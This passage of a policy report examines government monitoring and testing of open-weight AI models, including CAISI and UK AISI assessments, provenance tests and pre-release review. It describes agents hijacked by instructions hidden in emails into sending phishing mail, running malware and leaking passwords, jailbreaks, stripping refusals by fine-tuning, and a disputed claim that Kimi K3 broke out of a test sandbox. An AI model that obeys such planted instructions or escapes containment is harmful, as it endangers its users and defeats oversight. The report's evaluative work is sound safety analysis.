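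**Statistical tests of outputs** need only the ability to send a model questions, so they also work on a service whose weights are secret. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), gave pairs of models the same prompts and checked whether they chose the same next token more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the pairs they flagged were related, and they found 80 to 90% of all related pairs. The largest models tested had only 4 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for the larger models that matter most.

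With these error rates, a mass search could produce more false matches than correct ones. Suppose an institute tested 100,000 undocumented models against one base model, and 1,000 were derived from it. A test that found 85% of the derivatives and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce 850 correct matches and 990 false ones. The institute should therefore use output tests only on models it already has reason to suspect.

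### One base model and six copies

The example below shows how the tests work together. The base model has four weights: 0.80, −0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The verdicts on outputs are those expected of a full-sized model.

| Copy | Weights | Same hash? | Similarity to base | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded again under a new name | 0.80, −0.50, 0.30, 0.10 | Yes | 1.00 | Match |
| Compressed by rounding to the nearest quarter | 0.75, −0.50, 0.25, 0.00 | No | 0.99 | Very likely match |
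| Fine-tuned to stop refusing requests | 0.79, −0.52, 0.31, 0.12 | No | Just under 1.00 | Likely match on ordinary questions |
| Reordered to hide its origin | 0.30, 0.10, −0.50, 0.80 | No | 0.12 | Match |
| Smaller model trained on the base's answers | Different number of weights | No | Cannot be calculated | Uncertain |
| Base model offered as a service under another name | Secret | Cannot be checked | Cannot be calculated | Likely match |

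For the compressed copy, the sum of the products is 0.925, and dividing it by the two square roots (together about 0.931) gives 0.99.

The smaller model is the hardest case, because distillation copies none of the base model's weights. A match in the output test would not show whether the smaller model's developer had distilled the base model or altered a copy of it. The outputs might also match because the two models' developers used much of the same training data.

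These tests also can't determine whether a copy is dangerous. A fine-tuned version without safeguards and one that writes better Portuguese can both score just under 1.00. Officials can use the tests to identify which earlier results to consult, but someone still has to check what has changed.

### What a watch on one host misses

Hugging Face's public count excludes private folders, which only invited users can see, and models shared through file-sharing networks, company servers or portable drives. It also excludes what happens after a download. For example, a bank that downloads a model once and gives it to 50,000 employees adds one to the count.

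Other hosts have their own collections. Users in mainland China have had difficulty reaching Hugging Face since 2023, and many use mirrors (sites that copy its contents) or ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. An institute can read these sites much the same way, and it can match hashes to avoid counting exact copies twice. It may find it harder to get a foreign host to answer questions or remove files.

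A paid service that runs an open-weight model does not publish the copy it runs. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin checked 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers statistically different from those of Meta's published weights. Compression could explain some of these differences. An institute therefore cannot rely on a service's label to identify the exact version customers are using.

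### What a host can remove

In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 for breaking its content policy, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*, which relies on a report by the security publication Hive Security. Removing a model takes it out of search results and breaks any software that fetches it automatically. This should deter casual users, and because downloads are concentrated in a few popular copies, removing those could affect many people.

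After a host removes a model, anyone who has already downloaded it can upload it again. The host could block identical files by their hashes, but a compressed version would get through. Removing a well-known model would also take a long time if thousands of derivatives remained available. A host would achieve much more by acting within hours of release, before others had repackaged the model, than by acting after a month.

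A safety institute can usually only ask a host to remove a model. A request with test results and a list of known copies would give the host something to act on. But public requests draw attention to the model. After the warnings about Hugging Face's future that Qazinform describes, bloggers urged readers to download their favourite models while they still could.

### How far to rely on a private catalogue

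Those warnings followed Nvidia's agreement on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face. The sale has not gone through. *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, gives a price of $12.93 billion and an expected completion date in the first half of 2027. Its unnamed sources say the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI.

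As Hugging Face's owner, Nvidia would have a commercial interest in which models people find first, because it makes the chips that most large models run on and publishes models of its own. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). But Huang resigned in November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has pledged to keep fighting for open-source AI.

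There is no evidence that Nvidia plans to restrict the catalogue. But a new owner could lawfully limit the API, change how it counts downloads or stop publishing some fields, and a government that relied on them for monitoring could object but not prevent it. Hugging Face already has better information than the public. Longpre and colleagues warn that their public dashboard, which uses open data, is less precise than the internal logs behind their study.

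Using Hugging Face to discover models is still sensible, because no other site covers nearly as many. The institute should store its own daily copy of the metadata and hashes. At the size Laufer and colleagues report, these would take up less than a gigabyte for today's collection. It should also keep the weights of the models it considers most important. Three hundred models averaging 200 gigabytes would need 60 terabytes, a trivial expense for a government. The institute could also negotiate a written agreement for access to the internal download logs while Hugging Face and Nvidia are still keen to reassure regulators.

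### Which models deserve a closer look

Popularity alone would be a bad way to choose models, because an institute that worked down the list of most downloaded models would spend years on small, mostly harmless tools. 华尔街见闻 reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of past downloads where the size is known, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. The most downloaded model in the collection that Laufer and colleagues studied detects explicit images.

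A better method is to compare each model with others of its kind. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of notable open-weight models, gives each one a "relative adoption" score. GLM-5.3, for example, had reached 3.39 times its baseline a week after release. The index covered 817 models from 270 organisations in September 2026, so a small team can evidently keep up with the important releases.

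The evidence supports a rule under which an institute would look closely at any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is a new base model with more than 100 billion parameters, or one of the 20 highest-scoring open-weight models on public tests.
- It generates text or code and is among the 100 most downloaded models of similar size in its first 30 days, counting downloads of its derivatives.
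- Its name, tags or model card indicate that someone has removed its safeguards, and its base model already meets one of the other conditions.
- Its developer trained it for a high-risk field such as cyber-attacks or biology, whatever its size.

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement and should depend on how many staff the institute has. A closer look would mean reading the files, confirming the parent and deciding whether to run tests of dangerous capabilities, and it should happen quickly. 凤凰网, summarising Hugging Face's autumn report, gives a gap of two to five months between leading closed models and open ones with similar scores on some tests, so a danger found in a closed model can help the institute decide what to look for next in open ones.

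Qwen3.8-27B would qualify because of its downloads, and its "uncensored" version would qualify under the third condition. An altered copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had only 27,100 downloads in October, but it would also qualify because the original has 763 billion parameters. The explicit-image filter would not qualify.

Anyone who knew the rule could avoid the third condition by dropping the word "uncensored" and leaving the parent blank. To find out how common this is, the institute could check 300 randomly chosen models each month with the weight test. If it found no hidden derivatives, it could be about 95% confident that they made up less than 1% of the collection. In a collection of 3.2 million, that could still mean nearly 32,000 models. If the institute sampled only from the 44,000 models that account for nearly all downloads, the same result could still mean about 440 hidden derivatives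 among them.

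## American and British tests of open-weight models after release

The American institute, then called CAISI, published four assessments of its own between September 2025 and July 2026, all of Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, the British institute published an estimate of how far such models trail the best closed ones at cyber-attacks. The two institutes also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together that month.

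The table lists CAISI's own four assessments. The reference models are the ones it used for comparison.

| Models assessed | Published | What CAISI tested | Main reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Capability, cost, hijacking, safeguards, political content, adoption | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Capability, political content, adoption | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek's models |
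| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Capability, cost | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro |

### The first two assessments

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required CAISI to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI began by testing three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

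DeepSeek's security results were worse. An AI agent is a model that can use tools such as email, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. CAISI also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. With a common one, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

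The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. CAISI improved this test for Kimi K2 Thinking by asking questions in four languages. An English-only test would have missed most of the censorship, because the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic.

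Kimi K2 Thinking's abilities were uneven. It scored 93% on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5, but solved 40% of the hacking exercises in a benchmark called Cybench, where GPT-5 solved about 74%. Few people had adopted it. A month after release, it had been downloaded from Hugging Face a tenth as many times as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the capability scale

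In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90%, one point below Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark that asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers cannot tune a model for a test they have never seen, and the questions are unlikely to have leaked into its training data. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it had the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

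To combine the scores, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam marking. It gives each model a rating and each task a difficulty, and finds the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. If R is the rating and D is the difficulty, on the scale CAISI uses for its charts,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − R) ÷ 400))

A model whose rating equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so an extra 100 points multiply them by the fourth root of ten, about 1.8. A 50% chance has odds of 1, so an extra 100 points would raise it to 1.8 ÷ 2.8, or about 64%. They would raise a 10% chance to about 16% and a 90% chance to about 94%.

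V4 Pro's rating was 800, Opus 4.6's was 999 and GPT-5.5's was 1260. Under the rating formula, if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 has a 76% chance of solving it and GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.

CAISI turns a model's rating into a lag by finding when the best American models reached the same level. This lag is easy to remember but can mislead, because progress is not steady. V4 Pro's lag of eight months meant a deficit of 460 points against GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month. If American progress sped up, a Chinese model could stay eight months behind while its deficit in points grew.

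The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking would get a middling rating that describes neither skill well. CAISI partly deals with this by calculating a separate rating for cyber tasks.

### GLM-5.2 from release to report

The Beijing company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model seemed to match Opus 4.8 at agentic work, and that experts now disagreed mainly about how quickly China was catching up. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

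Preparing a large open-weight model for testing takes powerful servers and careful set-up. In March, NIST published a notice seeking companies that could do this for CAISI soon after a model's release. Hansen, a reporter for the technology publication MeriTalk, writes that NIST wanted companies to provide accurate, validated results, be able to expand capacity quickly, and keep no test data. Companies had until 10 March to respond, and NIST expected to award any contract by its third financial quarter, which ended in June.

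For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. The assessment does not name a contractor. CAISI chose a compressed version, with each weight stored in one byte instead of two, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes in the set-up. Scores on mathematics benchmarks fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics.

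The table gives CAISI's results on five of the nine benchmarks, as percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on part of the Chrome browser | 21.4 | No result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting software | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
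| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in public software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The five models score nearly the same on the science questions, so an institute that relied on those questions would conclude that GLM-5.2 was as capable as Opus 4.8. The first three benchmarks show a large gap between the two. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

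CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier. GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The six-month overall gap cannot be compared directly with V4 Pro's eight-month gap, because V4 Pro's rating included a test of abstract reasoning, on which it did badly, and CAISI did not assess GLM-5.2 on that subject.

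### Hijacking and safeguards in GLM-5.2

CAISI tested hijacking with 31 publicly available attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. It picked the most effective attack for each model and situation, as a real attacker would, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system then searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second result is weaker evidence because CAISI used only one malicious task and one delivery method.

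The safeguards were less consistent. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyber-attacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them even when the testers added a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, in which a model has to develop a working attack step by step. The refusals seem to depend on whether the user admits to a harmful purpose, which a competent attacker would not do.

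In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The results show that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than the American models, but not how much it would help someone make a weapon, so they provide little evidence about marginal risk.

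CAISI did not test a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone running the weights can edit out the refusals. A future assessment could include such a copy, which would better show what a determined attacker can use, and CAISI would not need to publish how it removed the safeguards.

### The British estimate of the gap

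*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AISI, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. Its first set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen suited people with technical training but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 practitioners and eight experts. Each model had five attempts at each task.

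At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

The second set used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI combined these results into an estimate that leading open-weight models trail by four to seven months. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

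The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On the range The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best cyber models even when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on that range must therefore be more than seven months.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The ranges also have no defenders trying to stop the attack, and a model may get stuck on them because it plans badly over long periods, not because it lacks hacking skill. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The results apply only to cyber abilities. AISI and CAISI used largely different tasks and both placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6, which makes the results more convincing.

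A four-month gap can still mean a large difference in capability. Mythos Preview, one of two closed models that made large gains in April 2026, scored 57% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 21%. AISI warns that its estimate of the gap cannot be used to predict when open-weight models will make the same gains. If the gap had stayed at four to seven months, they would have done so between August and November 2026.

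The study also found that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts could make up for some unreliability, but they would not help if the model always got stuck at the same step.

### Tests of Kimi K3

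Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, making it the only one of these government tests to be published before the weights were due. The way the model was hosted limited the testers to a few cyber tests.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. They ran code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious result, in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, but Kimi K3 never did. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this test, compared with 21.4% in the report CAISI had published six days earlier. Neither institute explained the difference, so small gaps between scores from separate reports are weak evidence of a difference in capability.

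On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. One success in ten is too few to establish the true rate, but testers should report the best attempt as well as the average, because the average doesn't show whether a model ever completed the attack.

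In August, Frontier Security, an American research company, said that Kimi K3 had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model from other systems during testing. The British institute wrote the sandbox software and offers it free to anyone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Frontier ran the test by itself and that the model did not try to break into other companies' systems.

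Accounts of a model escaping from the British institute are therefore misleading. The institute said it took no part in the test, that Frontier had provided no evidence for its claims, and that the problems came from how Frontier had configured the tool. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded that the lack of safeguards made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". In the joint assessment, the model never refused to attempt an attack, which supports his point about safeguards, but the assessment does not support the idea that Kimi K3 was among the best at hacking.

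### Disputes over the comparisons

All of CAISI's published assessments of open-weight models concern Chinese ones because of its instructions. Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the first assessment an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the word "adversary". DeepSeek's models did have serious security flaws, but they don't represent all foreign models, and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is evidence against Lutnick's generalisation.

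The 2026 safeguard tests also do not separate nationality from openness. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' extra filters on, as the public uses them, and the Chinese models without extra filters, as people who download the weights would run them. This fairly represents what each user gets, but every American model in the comparison was closed, so the results cannot show whether GLM-5.2 is weaker because it is Chinese or because it is open. CAISI could separate the two explanations by including an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, which it used as a reference in 2025.

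For the capability tests, by contrast, CAISI had the extra filters on the closed models switched off. This let it compare what the models can do, but ordinary customers of OpenAI or Anthropic would not have had the same access.

CAISI's conclusion about cost changed between assessments. In September 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had chosen GPT-5.4 mini after excluding American models that performed much worse or cost much more per token, so the comparison already favoured the American side.

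Token limits can also affect the results. CAISI allowed about a million tokens per task on some benchmarks, under a formula that counts input tokens at a reduced rate. A model that can solve a task but needs many tokens to do so would score better with a higher limit. AISI checked for this by repeating its short-task test with a limit of 50 million tokens and a larger set of 96 tasks, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before.

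Outsiders cannot check the questions or the marking in private benchmarks, but publishing the benchmarks would let developers train on them. The two institutes could run each other's private tests and report whether they get the same scores, without making the questions public.

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticises the emphasis on who is winning the AI race and argues that what the models can do is more pressing. The same criticism applies to the charts showing how many months open-weight models trail the frontier. A hospital's security team could act on the finding that an open-weight model sometimes takes over a small, poorly defended network without human help, but would learn little from being told that the model is six months behind. The institutes have published both kinds of result, and findings about what models can do deserve more prominence.

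### What a test can still change

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available. Testing an open-weight model shows them how much of that time has gone, but the results are only useful as a warning if they arrive quickly. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 took a month to appear, which is a quarter of a four-month gap.

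The finding on hijacking was a good reason for a government department or company not to let an agent built on R1-0528 read incoming email and hold passwords. A cloud company that offers an open-weight model could add its own filters where a test found the safeguards weak, but neither step affects someone who runs the weights privately.

A developer's next release may be easier to influence than a model it has already released. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August but planned to hold back its weights for about two weeks because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. CAISI had reported weeks earlier that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks, but there is no direct evidence that its report caused the delay.

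A delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights gives an institute a chance to influence the release. The joint report on Kimi K3 took one week from launch, which shows that testers can produce a short warning in that time. The full assessment of GLM-5.2 took three times as long, not counting the wait for publication.

### The American institute in November 2026

CAISI could download GLM-5.2 without permission, but the White House could still stop it from publishing its findings. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to halt its public assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. CAISI continued to test models internally.

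On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). He argued that developers of models and benchmarks would benefit. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments appeared in July, so either the halt was incomplete or officials made exceptions.

The institute lost two leaders during the same period. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, Rozen reported for Reuters. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over temporarily.

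The government also became less open about its pre-release tests. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that an announcement of testing agreements with the three companies disappeared within a week of its publication on 5 May. Reuters could not find out why.

On 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department why the White House had removed both directors, why the testing agreements had disappeared from the website, and why CAISI could not publish its assessments (Khanna, 2026). He wanted answers by 1 September. He also accused CAISI of refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. CAISI had published such findings for DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, but its assessments of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 do not include any.

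In November the institute, now called CAISSI, still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. The newest item on NIST's page for CAISSI was the July assessment of GLM-5.2. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

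CAISI receives $10 million a year, which AP puts at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer reports a smaller funding gap, of almost six times, and says the British institute employs more than three times as many people. It also notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic published safety information about their latest models that summer, they credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. The companies choose what to publish, so CAISI may have found problems that they left out.

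Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked AP what role government testing has if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. One obvious role is testing Chinese open-weight models, because American companies have little reason to pay for thorough public tests of a competitor's model. Private tests are also hard to judge when nobody else has seen the details, as the disagreement over Frontier Security's claims shows.

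## Whether the US government should review weights before publication

Tests that begin after a developer publishes a model's weights cannot change the decision to publish. In 2024 the US government considered whether to intervene before publication. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked the Commerce Department for advice on open-weight models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gathered 332 public comments. NTIA's resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), recommended that the government watch these models closely but not restrict them yet.

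### Marginal risk as a test

NTIA built its advice on marginal risk. Rishi Bommasani and other researchers at Stanford and Princeton had put this idea at the centre of a policy brief in December 2023, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met all of these conditions:

- Publishing the weights makes the risk greater than it would be if the developer kept them private.
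- The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
- The risk goes beyond what people can already do with weights that are public.

Suppose a new open-weight model writes convincing phishing emails. If closed chatbots write them just as readily, publishing the weights adds no marginal risk. If only a downloadable model will write thousands of them without a company noticing, the release might add some, unless last year's open-weight models could do the same.

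This test stops officials from treating an open-weight model more harshly than an equally dangerous alternative. But the baseline rises with every release. If a reviewer accepted any model up to 10% more capable than the best one already public, ten releases could make open-weight models 2.6 times as capable without any of them failing the test. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another. A reviewer therefore also needs an absolute limit.

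NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. That was ten months before Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4. NTIA also saw a problem with waiting for proof, because researchers mostly study models that are already public and might find the evidence for restricting a model only after its release.

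### What became of NTIA's plan

NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. Officials would keep a list of possible harms, each with early warning signs, a threshold and a set of responses. They would also decide which models needed testing before their weights became public, and publish the results where possible.

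Much of the warning would come from closed models. NTIA called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it the "policymaking runway". The table shows an example entry for such a list, using the British and American cyber tests of July 2026. Its threshold is only an illustration.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Possible harm | Unskilled attackers use a downloaded model to take over small company networks |
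| Warning sign | Average progress of the best closed models through The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack |
| Threshold | 24 steps |
| Runway | Four to seven months |
| Response | Test the next leading open-weight models before release; help small companies fix their systems |

The best American models averaged 28.5 steps in July, so this entry would already have called for action.

NTIA's possible responses included banning a model's distribution, allowing public use only through the developer's servers, and making hosting sites remove restricted weights. It wanted significant evidence before any of these were used. It also thought that controls on dangerous materials, better email filters and similar measures would often work better. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, makes a similar case against regulating who may build, copy or distribute models. But email filters do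 not help against every attack, and a small business may take months to fix its software.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts. This ended the policy that had produced NTIA's report, though the report itself remained. CAISI and the British institute have since done some of the monitoring by measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. There is no public sign that American officials set the thresholds or agreed on responses, so no one has to act on a worrying result.

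The Commerce Department reached a similar judgement about restrictions in a January 2025 export rule, which exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reasoning that the benefits of publishing without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The department began withdrawing the whole rule that May.

### How OpenAI reviewed gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first examined whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats.

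OpenAI's researchers then tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained private copies to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. They assumed the attacker had technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

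Overall, the altered copies scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below High. In biology they were generally stronger than the other open-weight models. But on most of those tests, an existing open-weight model already scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more sets of tests with OpenAI. In these, the altered copies scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528.

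OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the High capability threshold. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and OpenAI released the model.

This was a better test of an open-weight release than checking how often the unaltered model refuses, but it probably overstated the marginal risk because the researchers did not give the rival models the same hostile training. Two of those rivals, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so the baseline for comparison changed during the review.

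The main weakness was that OpenAI controlled the process. The company defined what counted as High, chose the questions, ran most of the tests and made the decision, and it had a commercial interest in the outcome. A safety institute would be more independent but might struggle to pay for the tests. Running one attack with the budget OpenAI assumed would use up a large part of the American institute's $10 million a year.

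### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration took up pre-release review after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model was very good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials talked of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines; Trump chose something much weaker.

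On 2 June 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

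Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early to protect critical infrastructure. According to the White House text, this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance for releasing AI models.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The classified process concerns only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently not qualify.

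The safety institute has no role of its own in the order. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is one of several officials the departments in charge must consult, and BGR notes that the May draft had left him out. CAISI had announced testing agreements a month before the order, although *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release.

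The order does not penalize companies that decline to take part. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that these companies may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

### An unpublished framework for closed models

Officials had finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and showed it to companies the next day. They did not publish it, so outsiders know about it only from what unnamed people told reporters.

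Sources told Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though neither condition is clearly defined. Officials from several offices would share the review. They would keep the models in high-security environments, log who used them, and limit employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If she is right, the review would also limit how the company uses a model internally before release, which many earlier proposals did not address.

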